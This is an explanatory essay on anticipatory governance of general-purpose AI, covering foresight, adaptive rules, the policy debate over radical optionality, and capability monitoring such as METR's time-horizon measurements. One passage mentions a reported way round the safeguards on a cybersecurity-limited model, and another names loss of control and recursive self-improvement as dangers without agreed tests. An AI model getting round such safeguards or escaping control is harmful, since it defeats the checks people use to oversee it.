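# Anticipatory governance of general-purpose AI: monitoring, foresight, adaptive rules and staged access

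## What anticipatory governance is and where the idea came from

Anticipatory governance is the standing capacity to foresee, monitor and steer an emerging technology while it can still be steered. Researchers developed the idea in the 2000s, mainly in work on nanotechnology, and governments and international organisations now apply it to artificial intelligence. For AI it takes four main forms: monitoring what systems can do and what has gone wrong with them, anticipating what might happen next, writing rules that include a procedure for changing them, and staging access, in which a developer opens a new model to successively larger groups. Governance here includes the choices of companies, standards bodies and laboratories as well as those of regulators.

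### Why general-purpose AI is hard to regulate product by product

Regulators usually assess a product for a particular use, such as whether a medical device works for the condition it treats or whether a car is safe on the road. This approach suits general-purpose AI poorly. A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of task, and firms can build it into many products. The same model may draft contracts in one product, write software in another and answer patients' questions in a third. Each regulator sees only the products in its own area, but a flaw in the model can affect all three at once. The difficulty is greatest with frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time, because nobody has long experience with anything as capable.

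It is also hard to know what a model can do. Developers train it on a very large body of data instead of programming each ability, then test it to find out what it has learned, but the tests cover only what the testers thought to try. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI regulation, that AI systems may have capabilities that even their creators do not know about at first. Outsiders know even less. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), through which mostly wealthy countries coordinate policy, observed in *Shaping technology development through anticipation and governance* that the range of generative AI's abilities surprised many people. A regulator that approves a model for a stated use on release day may therefore be relying on an incomplete account of the model.

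### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Technology tends to change faster than the laws meant to govern it, which scholars of regulation call the pacing problem. Legislatures can take years to pass a statute, agencies need more time to write the detailed rules, and courts are often slower still. As a result, some technologies fall under rules written for older ones, and others under no rules at all. Winter and Bullock add that, within government, recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers all take years, so an agency that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably finish too late.

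Besides speed, regulators face what Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the "dilemma of control". Early on, nobody can predict a technology's social effects well enough to know what to control. By the time the effects are apparent, the technology may be too embedded in the economy and daily life to control easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why. A new technology is still changing, and its effects emerge only as firms deploy it at scale and people adjust their behaviour around it. This process also creates groups with an interest in keeping the technology as it is, and they resist control once the case for it becomes clear.

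The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma need different remedies. A parliament that could legislate overnight would solve the pacing problem, but in a technology's early years it still would not know what rules to write. General-purpose AI may present both halves of the dilemma at once, because businesses can build a new model into their products while testers are still learning what it does.

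Collingridge did not think that better prediction of social consequences would resolve the dilemma he described, and neither did the researchers who first made anticipatory governance into a programme.

### From nanotechnology to AI

In 2003 the United States Congress passed a law on nanotechnology research that also required work on the technology's social implications and regular public input. The National Science Foundation funded a Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University under that law, with $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010. The centre made "anticipatory governance" its central aim. The phrase had hardly appeared in the literature before 2001. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) named three components of anticipatory governance: foresight, engagement and integration.

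Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, describes how the centre put foresight, engagement and integration into practice. For foresight, it wrote several plausible futures for people to discuss, without picking one as the forecast. For engagement, it ran a National Citizens' Technology Forum in 2008, in which members of the public in six places across the country deliberated on nanotechnology and human enhancement. For integration, social scientists worked alongside natural scientists and engineers. One project trained ten doctoral students to carry out twenty laboratory studies across North America, Western Europe and East Asia. Barben and colleagues thought the three components had to be built together because they depend on one another. Members of a citizens' forum need scenarios to discuss, and social scientists in a laboratory need to know what the public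 values.

Guston reports that the centre's work sometimes changed what scientists did. For example, a group developing a device to detect disease before symptoms appear changed the focus of its research after a scenario workshop. This is the centre's own account, and it concerns the direction of research. As a university centre, it could try to persuade laboratories but had no power to keep a product off the market.

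Guston returned to the idea in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), where he defines it as a broad capacity, spread through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". The last phrase reflects Collingridge's dilemma, since it implies that society has to act before a technology becomes too entrenched to control. Guston also answers critics who held that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that the programme's close work with scientists made it complicit in their hubris. The first criticism applies at least as well to general-purpose AI.

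Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to US Vice President Al Gore, used the term in response to a different problem, a White House that lurched from crisis to crisis. In *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2009), he proposed combining a foresight system, a network to connect foresight with policy, a feedback system to measure whether policies were working, and an open-minded institutional culture. His proposal was aimed at government, whereas Guston's programme was aimed at laboratories and the public. Some later OECD work follows Fuerth's emphasis. In *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice*, Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery (2022) use the term for foresight that a government has embedded throughout its work, from analysis to decisions, and cite Finland, Singapore and Canada among their examples.

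Parts of both traditions appear in the OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, which science ministers welcomed in April 2024. The framework has five elements and covers emerging technologies in general. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) then applied each element to AI.

| Element of the 2024 framework | Examples for AI in Perset and colleagues |
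|---|---|
| Embedding values throughout innovation | The OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024 |
| Foresight and technology assessment | An OECD monitor of AI incidents; an expert group that has studied possible AI futures since July 2023 |
| Engaging stakeholders and society | Public consultations; a network of more than 400 AI experts |
| Agile and adaptive regulation | Regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator waives some rules while a firm tests a product, typically for about six months; technical standards |
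| International cooperation | The G7's Hiroshima AI Process; the Council of Europe's convention on AI |

Most of these examples predate the 2024 framework, and many are the OECD's own programmes. Perset and colleagues show that existing work fits under the five headings. They do not measure whether that work changed any government's decision about AI, and they describe many efforts in the field as still at an early stage.

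### Capacity or prediction

Writers use "anticipatory governance" to mean either building the capacity to respond to many possible futures or predicting one future and regulating for it in advance. These two meanings lead to very different policies.

The originators of anticipatory governance used "anticipation" to mean a kind of capacity. Guston traces the word to Latin words for taking something into possession beforehand, connects it with "capability", and denies that it is a synonym for "predict". The OECD's *Anticipatory Innovation Governance* (2020) also describes a capacity to explore possibilities, experiment and keep learning. Perset and colleagues include an explanation of foresight in which the objective is not to "get the future right".

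Winter and Bullock use the term in the predictive sense. They describe its proponents as optimistic that regulators can foresee the course of a technology and put effective rules in place before anyone needs them. Winter and Bullock object that governments have been very bad at this, citing the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law that tried to deal with home taping in advance. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Expert bodies can also forecast badly. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing at roughly 25% a year.

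These are good reasons to distrust detailed rules that depend on one forecast, but much weaker reasons to oppose capacity-building. Although Winter and Bullock reject anticipatory governance by name, their own proposal is close to what Guston meant by it. Under this proposal, which they call radical optionality, the government would build up its ability to regulate while avoiding overregulation in the short term.

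The confusion is not only a matter of words, because people who set out to explore many futures often end up planning for one. Muiderman (2022), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Sustainable Futures*, studied how this happens in climate and sustainability policy. The thesis includes a review of 144 articles, written with three colleagues, which sorts the literature into four approaches:

- **Probable futures.** Planners estimate how likely different futures are and choose policies that reduce the risks.
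- **Plausible futures.** Several futures are possible and nobody can rank them reliably, so the task is to prepare society to cope with any of them.
- **Pluralistic futures.** People with different views of the world imagine new futures together, in order to bring about one they want.
- **Performative futures.** Every claim about the future is a political act in the present, and the analyst's job is to ask what it makes possible and whom it benefits.

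The four approaches lead to different questions about a forecast that AI will transform the economy within ten years. A planner concerned with probable futures would ask how likely it is. Someone working with plausible futures would treat it as one scenario and check whether current institutions could cope with it and with its opposite. Someone taking the pluralistic approach would ask the people affected whether they want a different economy altogether. A scholar of performative futures would look at who gains money or authority when officials believe the forecast.

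"Anticipatory governance" covers several approaches, so the term alone does not identify which one an author means. Nor do the methods, since Muiderman finds that scenarios and similar tools are used across the approaches for different purposes. Individual authors are also hard to place. Muiderman uses Fuerth to illustrate the approach based on probable futures, but warns that the categories are ideal types. Fuerth himself distinguished foresight, which yields conditional estimates, from "vision", which makes predictions.

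Evidence from practice is more troubling for the capacity sense. Muiderman examined planning processes in West Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Central America, along with an international initiative on food systems. Most practitioners combined several ideas of the future, yet the resulting policies were rather technocratic and oriented towards prediction. None of these cases concerned AI, but the pressure towards such policies seems likely to be general, because a ministry that consults on several scenarios still has to write a single budget.

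### From signal to action

Capacity is of little use unless it can lead to a decision, which takes four steps. First, someone notices a signal, such as a test result showing that a new model can do something its predecessor could not. Someone with the right expertise then judges whether it matters. Next, a rule sets out what follows from that judgement. Finally, someone with the power to act does so.

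Fuerth described much of this chain in 2009. He wanted specialised systems to track weak signals, or faint early signs of change, and pass them on for constant evaluation, while analysts tested possible policy responses before anyone needed them. He also described a case where the chain broke. The US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the government, had for some time been publishing forecasts that drew on several years of work by scholars, sometimes hundreds of them. The forecasts were unclassified and circulated freely, but as far as Fuerth could tell, they had done little to change how executive-branch officials thought.

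In that case the failure came after people had noticed signals and experts had judged them. According to Fuerth, the connection between foresight and policy was especially weak at the White House, where emergencies pushed longer-term questions aside. This is a former insider's impression, and he does not measure the forecasts' influence. To strengthen the connection, he argued that every policy sent to the president for approval should come with information streams to watch, preset indicators of performance, and periodic audits by teams that report independently to higher levels. A preset indicator is close to a trigger, meaning a condition stated in advance that requires a stated action once it is met. But the audits he proposed led only to a report for senior officials to consider and did not require them to act.

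The last link depends heavily on who listens to the foresight teams. Prítyi and colleagues interviewed foresight experts from established public bodies and found that successful systems consistently had support from senior civil servants or elected politicians. They acknowledge that their interviewees were not a representative sample, but the finding fits Fuerth's experience. Singapore's central foresight unit sits inside the Prime Minister's Office, and Canada's reports to a committee of the country's most senior civil servants.

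### Prohibition and licensing

In debates about AI, anticipatory governance often appears alongside two stricter designs. Winter and Bullock discuss all three together as positions held by people who want more regulation sooner. Guston, by contrast, placed anticipatory governance between "doing" and "banning" a technology, and counted licences among the options in that range.

A prohibition is a rule that forbids an activity and provides no routine way to get permission for it. A law against AI research would be an example.

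A licensing regime makes an activity unlawful until an authority approves it. Winter and Bullock give the example of a system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. Under such a system, companies could develop only AI that they had already proved safe.

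## The case for preparing before the evidence is in

Governments have to settle on a policy towards AI before they know how much harm or good it will do. A legislature that bans AI research is betting on one answer, and a legislature that leaves the technology alone is betting on another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew on the histories of the internet, consumer products and energy, and concluded that policymakers often find themselves in this position. The argument for anticipatory governance is that a government can prepare for several answers at once:

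1. AI may cause severe harm, and it may also bring very large benefits.
2. Nobody knows how much of either to expect, or when.
3. Institutions that can govern AI competently take years to build.
4. A government that has to act without them will act too late, too harshly, or both.
5. Governments should therefore start building those institutions now.

A government that accepted this conclusion would hire engineers, set up secure testing and draft legal powers, but it would not yet forbid anything. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore support this policy if they accept the claims about institutions.

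### Radical optionality

The essay in which Winter and Bullock set out radical optionality, published in April 2026 by the Institute for Law & AI, is a detailed version of this argument. It starts from four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years. By this they mean AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
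- There is profound uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will create, and how society should handle them.
- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- The institutions for that oversight will take years to build, so society cannot wait until the technology arrives.

Winter and Bullock leave the defence of the first assumption to others. The third matters more than it may seem, because the capacity to intervene would be a waste of money if governments never needed it.

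Winter and Bullock therefore advise building capacity first and holding back on strict rules. They want to increase "optionality", the range of good choices still open to a government when it has to decide. They recommend reporting duties for developers, legal protection for employees who warn officials about dangers, rules that take effect only under stated conditions, more testing of models, and better protection against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They put the most emphasis on hiring, and suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. They also urge Congress not to override state AI laws until it has a federal replacement, since doing so earlier would only remove options.

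The radical part is the scale of the commitment, described as "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" in a passage that Jack Clark quotes with approval in *Import AI 456*. Winter and Bullock argue that, because the stakes are so high, even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth adopting. This reasoning is too permissive to set priorities, because advocates of almost any proposal can claim it has a 5% chance of helping. Expertise may also be a tighter constraint than money. The essay itself describes it as scarce, and an agency that assigns experts to ineffective projects has fewer available for useful work.

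### How well the premises hold up

The claim that AI may do serious harm has become easier to defend. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* says there is enough real-world evidence that frontier systems can help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology, but that nobody knows how, when or to what extent the risks will materialise. Developers' incentives add to the concern. Kolt (2024) argues that leading AI companies are under pressure to outpace one another and are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harms their systems cause.

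Uncertainty is a reason to prepare, but it also makes it harder to know what to prepare. An agency that has learned to inspect a few large companies would be poorly prepared if the danger came from many small ones. Winter and Bullock concede that their own proposal depends on predictions that transformative AI may arrive and would have military uses. These predictions are much broader than a forecast of which product consumers will buy. But a government cannot build capacity for every possible future, so it still needs some view of which are most likely or most serious.

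The claim about lead times is plausible, though its proponents argue for it without measuring it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that serious intervention would fall to the US federal government, which has far more regulatory resources than the states, and that it could not acquire the necessary expertise in days or even months. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, reached a similar view when it reviewed a proposed federal framework for frontier AI. It found that the proposal gave single sentences to work that would take years. It also found no agreed methods for evaluating several of the dangers the framework covers, including loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Part of the delay is therefore scientific, because even an agency that hires quickly may have to wait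 for the tests it needs to be invented.

One case supports the claim that late action is harsher. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and that the company responded by disabling the models for everyone. Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way round the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, notes that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

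Bullock objects that the government seemed to have been caught by surprise, and that it used powers not designed for AI, with no due process for the company. He takes no position on whether the order was wise. The episode is good evidence that a government without suitable powers will use unsuitable ones, but weaker evidence that preparation would have produced a milder order. Officials had known about Mythos's abilities for two months, and the Commerce Department already had a centre that tested frontier models. The department's order may have reflected a preference for firm action as well as a lack of alternatives. By the end of June, it had authorised release to specific trusted partners.

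### What the Audio Home Recording Act shows

Winter and Bullock's main historical example against predictive regulation, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, also supports a different lesson.

In 1987 Sony introduced digital audio tape, which raised the prospect of consumers copying recordings repeatedly with no loss of quality. Five years later, Congress put a 2% levy on digital music recorders, up to $8 per device, and required manufacturers to include a lock that stopped people from making copies of copies (Authors Alliance, *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)*, 2026). In return, consumers could copy music for private use without fear of a lawsuit.

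Congress had assumed that digital audio tape would become a household standard, but it never did. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* also traces a large gap in the Act to its definition of a "digital musical recording", which excluded music stored on an object that also held computer programs, such as a hard drive. The record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player. A federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply because the Rio only took music from computers, though the judges recognised that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

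Winter and Bullock see this as a failure of prediction. The Authors Alliance, a US authors' organisation, blames ignorance of technology that already existed. Engineers knew in 1992 that any machine able to process digital data could handle digital music, and any technologist could have told Congress so. Both explanations are partly right, because the bet on tape was a bad forecast, while the exemption for computers was a mistake about the present. A few people in the room who understood computers could have prevented the second error without any better forecasting. The Act is therefore at least as strong an argument for building expertise as for distrusting foresight.

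Winter and Bullock also argue that rules are hard to undo. The 1992 Act still occupies a chapter of US copyright law, although its royalty fund had paid out all its money by 2015. An obsolete rule like this does little damage, but a mistaken rule that still binds companies is more serious. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) explains that such a rule might last because US agencies have to go through so many procedural steps to change a rule that they often avoid trying. The same problem could affect radical optionality, which relies on agencies to update definitions quickly.

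None of this is an objection to anticipatory governance in Guston's sense. The OECD's *Anticipatory innovation*, which cites him, warns against relying on forecasts, which tend to fail at major shifts, when people need them most. But Guston's programme differs from Winter and Bullock's. The capacity described in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* extends to scientists and the public, whereas Winter and Bullock concentrate on government agencies. Guston's centre also tried to influence research still under way. Winter and Bullock would mostly leave the direction of AI to its developers until the case for intervention becomes clear. Radical optionality is best understood as a narrower version of capacity-building, with a presumption against substantive rules for now.

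### Permissionless innovation

Some people think even this goes too far. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, argues that new technologies should be "born free". Under permissionless innovation, people may by default develop and sell a new technology without prior approval. The government steps in early only if someone makes a compelling case that the invention will do serious harm, Thierer told the Manhattan Institute, another think tank, in an interview. Otherwise it deals with problems as they arise.

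Thierer argues that societies learn what a technology is good for, and how to make it safe, largely by using it. In *Permissionless Innovation*, published by the Mercatus Center, he warns that policy guided by hypothetical worst cases makes this learning, and the economic gains that come with it, less likely. He points to the American internet industry as proof of what light regulation can achieve. In testimony to Congress in 2025, he said the US digital economy had a gross output of more than $4 trillion in 2022. He also argued that existing law covers AI-related harms through civil rights statutes, product recalls, consumer protection and ordinary lawsuits. He asked Congress for a "learning period", a moratorium on many state AI rules.

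Dickinson argues that lawmakers cannot gather the detailed, local and changing knowledge that a good rule for a new technology would require, and that the companies with the most at stake will lobby hardest and may shape the rule to suit themselves. Small competitors then suffer most. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, Bluesky stopped operating in the state and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. Dickinson prefers general principles, such as the law of fraud and negligence, which judges can apply to new technologies case by case.

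These are strong arguments against writing detailed rules early. They are weaker against a testing laboratory or a hiring programme, which place almost no burden on start-ups. Waiting to write rules also leaves a gap in the law. Winter and Bullock note that a company could probably have released a model with Mythos's abilities to the public without warning and broken no law. A lawsuit afterwards might compensate some victims, but only if they could trace the attack and the company could pay.

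The disagreement is clearest over the meaning of an option. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) borrows the idea of a real option from finance, where it means the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. A regulator who waits keeps the option to act when more is known. Rinehart concludes that waiting is often the best response to a widening gap between technology and law. Winter and Bullock use the same idea to argue for urgent preparation.

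Economic research on how firms adopt AI helps show what divides them. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) distinguishes a firm that waits from one that runs a pilot project. Both can decide later whether to deploy AI, but only the second has learned anything about how to use it. The paper also draws on earlier research that says a delayed decision counts as a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act, a limited downside and a meaningful decision to make later. A government without experts or suitable powers barely meets the first condition. Rinehart, who holds that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, comes close to conceding the point, because detecting a dangerous capability takes people who know how to test for it.

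### The precautionary principle

People at the other end of the debate want strict rules now, and many of them appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes in several versions. The hard version forbids any activity that might endanger the public until its promoters prove that it is safe. Winter and Bullock reject this version because every revolutionary technology carries some risk, so the rule would block transformative AI for the foreseeable future. The rule also ignores the harm that a prohibition can do. Their example is nuclear power, where they believe heavy regulation led people to burn more fossil fuel, causing air pollution that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

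A milder version has long been part of European policy. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), citing a European Commission statement from 2000, gives three conditions for using it: a potential harm is scientifically uncertain, it would be serious or irreversible, and inaction carries more risk than proportionate preventive measures. Winter and Bullock accept that a principle that weighs the downsides of acting against those of not acting could be compatible with their approach.

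The best case for strict rules now begins with harms that leave no opportunity to learn, and it does not depend on the hard version. Thierer's method of trial and error works when the errors are small enough to survive. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. They were among the world's leading experts, and they discovered their mistake only when the bomb went off. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation.

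*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) takes up work by Grant and Quiggin (2013) on choices in which some outcomes are missing from the decision-maker's list. Suppose that rapid AI development looks better than a cautious policy in every outcome anyone has thought of, but could bring harmful surprises. The cautious policy is still the better choice if its minimum advantage in the unlisted outcomes, multiplied by the weight the decision-maker gives them, exceeds the advantage of rapid development in the listed ones. The weight is hard to choose because nobody can describe the outcomes it applies to.

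Collingridge's dilemma gives the precautionary side another argument. Winter and Bullock assume that a government can build capacity now and impose strict rules later if it has to. But by then businesses may depend on AI, and their owners may have the political strength to resist. The government would have the experts and the legal powers but could no longer use them without unacceptable disruption. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy reports, suggests that policymakers can stop considering an option early. It found that the reports largely left out the possibility of slowing or refusing AI adoption. It proposes putting the burden on promoters instead and asking what evidence of benefits justifies the technology's spread.

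Winter and Bullock reply that restrictions in democracies might not make a catastrophe less likely, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. They add that powerful AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the stakes may be enormous on both sides. When nobody can calculate the balance, they rely on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That is a reasonable starting point for most inventions, but it is less reassuring about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a technology that wiped out humanity.

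Strict rules also need capable institutions. In the June 2026 podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discussed the danger that Europe's precautionary approach would produce regulation without the expertise to enforce it. An authority that requires proof of safety needs staff who can tell a good proof from a bad one. Supporters of strict rules therefore have their own reasons to want this expertise, though they would not accept it as a substitute for the rules.

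### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. The figures are illustrative and are not estimates of the risks from AI.

Suppose that AI will cause a harm of 100 with probability *p*. A strict rule adopted now prevents the harm entirely but imposes a loss of 15, mainly in forgone benefits. A government that waits unprepared loses nothing unless the harm appears. If it does, society suffers 80 of the harm before the government can stop the rest, and the strict rule still imposes its loss of 15. A government that builds capacity spends 2 now. If the harm appears, the government responds sooner, so society suffers only 20 of the harm, plus the loss of 15 from the rule.

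| Policy | Total cost if no harm appears | Total cost if harm appears | Expected cost | Expected cost at *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule now | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Wait unprepared | 0 | 95 | 95*p* | 19 |
| Build capacity | 2 | 37 | 2 + 35*p* | 9 |

Capacity costs less than waiting when *p* is above 2/60, or about 0.03, and less than the strict rule when *p* is below 13/35, or about 0.37. If the only choices were to wait or to adopt the strict rule, the strict rule would cost less when *p* is above 15/95, or about 0.16. Someone who put the probability at 0.1 would then prefer to wait, and someone who put it at 0.3 would prefer the strict rule, but both would prefer capacity if it were a third choice.

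The result depends heavily on how well the prepared response works. If it stops only half the harm, the expected cost of capacity rises to 2 + 65*p*, and the strict rule has the lower expected cost above a probability of just 0.2. A prepared government's ability to limit a serious AI-related harm is therefore as important as the probability of the harm, and there is much less evidence about that ability. The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens treat the ability to limit harm after it has begun as a form of governance in its own right, which they call resilience.

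Assuming that a strict rule works perfectly is also generous. The Audio Home Recording Act, for example, left most digital copying untouched. If a strict AI rule left 22 or more units of the harm in place, it would never be cheaper than capacity, whatever the probability.

The example also holds the probability fixed, but policy can change it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a model in which safety knowledge accumulates and lowers the hazard, and developers build that knowledge with the same computing power they use to make AI more capable. On that view, the value of a delay depends on how much safety research gets done in the meantime.

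Irreversible harm could reverse the result. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 100, with the same proportions and the same costs of regulation, the strict rule would become cheaper than capacity at a probability of about 0.6%. For human extinction, a response that begins after the harm appears may be useless. People who agree about the value of institutions can still disagree about strict rules because some of them have a much worse outcome in mind.

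The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the harm comes and officials ignore their own experts, as Fuerth thought the White House had ignored long-range forecasts. It already includes the case in which the harm never comes and the government has spent 2 for nothing. At *p* = 0.2, if officials used the capacity only half the time they needed it, its expected cost would rise from 9 to 15, the same as the strict rule. If they used it less than one time in six, waiting unprepared would have a lower expected cost.

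Governments may also use their new powers when they should not. Bullock (2026) admits that he cannot promise that nobody will abuse them. Clark, who works at Anthropic and supports the recommendations, is more worried. He warns that a sufficiently motivated government can turn a power into something far more forceful than its drafters intended. If having the capacity led a government to impose the strict rule in half the cases where no harm was coming, the expected cost of capacity at *p* = 0.2 would also rise to 15.

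Governments can abuse their power in worse ways than by imposing a needless rule. Winter and Bullock believe that the US government misused wartime and national security powers in 2026 to punish Anthropic for lawful positions it had taken in a contract negotiation, so they do not propose wider emergency powers. But they acknowledge that the worst scenarios, such as a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen, would require the executive to act quickly and decisively. Withholding those powers makes abuse less likely, but it may also mean that a prepared government can prevent less of the harm.

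## Monitoring AI capabilities, incidents and use

A prepared government can limit a harm only if it finds out in time. Monitoring is the regular collection of evidence about what AI systems can do, how people use them and what has gone wrong. It covers the present and the recent past, whereas foresight covers what might come next. It also differs from an audit, in which someone checks whether a company has kept a promise or obeyed a rule. Monitoring may show, for example, that models have become much better at writing software, even if no company has broken a promise. It does not require surveillance of users. An official who wants to know how many hospitals rely on a model needs only a total, not patients' conversations.

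Monitoring can also help governments write better rules later. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of California's frontier AI law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) see the law as a way to ease the choice between acting too early and too late, because it makes companies produce evidence that future policies can use.

### What to monitor

Capability tests can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, but they do not show whether anyone will use a model dangerously. Incident records show what has gone wrong, but only afterwards. Governments also need to know how widely people use a system, since a mediocre model in a thousand hospitals could do more harm than a highly capable one in a laboratory. AI companies hold most of this evidence, and some publish statistics without exposing individual users. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, reports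 the kinds of work people do with its Claude models.

Computing resources are relatively easy to count. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, so a government that knows who has the chips knows roughly who could train one. Laws in California and New York cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they place extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But computing power is only a rough guide to capability, because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations.

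Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, is the hardest use to observe. A company may use a model for months before the public hears of it, and the model may be helping to build its successor. In a rare outside look at such use, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there.

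Outsiders cannot check that conclusion. Anthropic let METR publish its main findings about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that evidence had been redacted and which findings depended on it. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

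### METR's time horizons

METR is best known for measuring AI capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In the organisation's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold growth a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, or less than fourfold growth a year.

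Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the method. People with the relevant skills attempt each task, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts each task about eight times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance that the model completes a task, *t* is the time a human needs for it, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

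If *b* is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model would succeed 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks with checkable answers, but this does not mean that anyone could safely leave them to work alone for that long. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR does not publish a 99% horizon because an accurate one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

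AI capabilities become harder to measure as models improve faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, gives an example. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR had predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could do nearly every task in the test suite, which left few that could distinguish between strong models. For many of the longest tasks, METR had only guessed how long a human would take.

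Longer tasks would help but are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars.

AI performance is even harder to test on work that a computer cannot mark. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored. Newsroom America reported that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are informative, but each depends on human graders, who are slow and can disagree.

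Two reanalyses test the reliability of METR's time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether difficulty for AI rises steadily with human completion time. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. A model therefore needs to improve much less to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

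A third critic doubts that the trend describes ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the 80% horizon with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. They were extrapolated from a different capability index, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's own measurements. But METR agrees with part of the criticism. Its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and its agents did much worse when people judged the results as a whole than when the results were checked automatically.

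Officials should therefore trust the direction and speed of the trend more than any particular horizon. The speed also affects how often they need new evidence. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by almost 80% between quarterly reports, and an annual report may describe models with a tenth of the current horizon by the time the next one is published.

### Counting incidents from the press

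The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor takes its cases from news reports. Software scans a large feed of articles, picks out those about harm involving AI, and groups the ones that describe the same event. The OECD distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system has contributed to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. The monitor is public, covers many countries, and does not need companies to cooperate.

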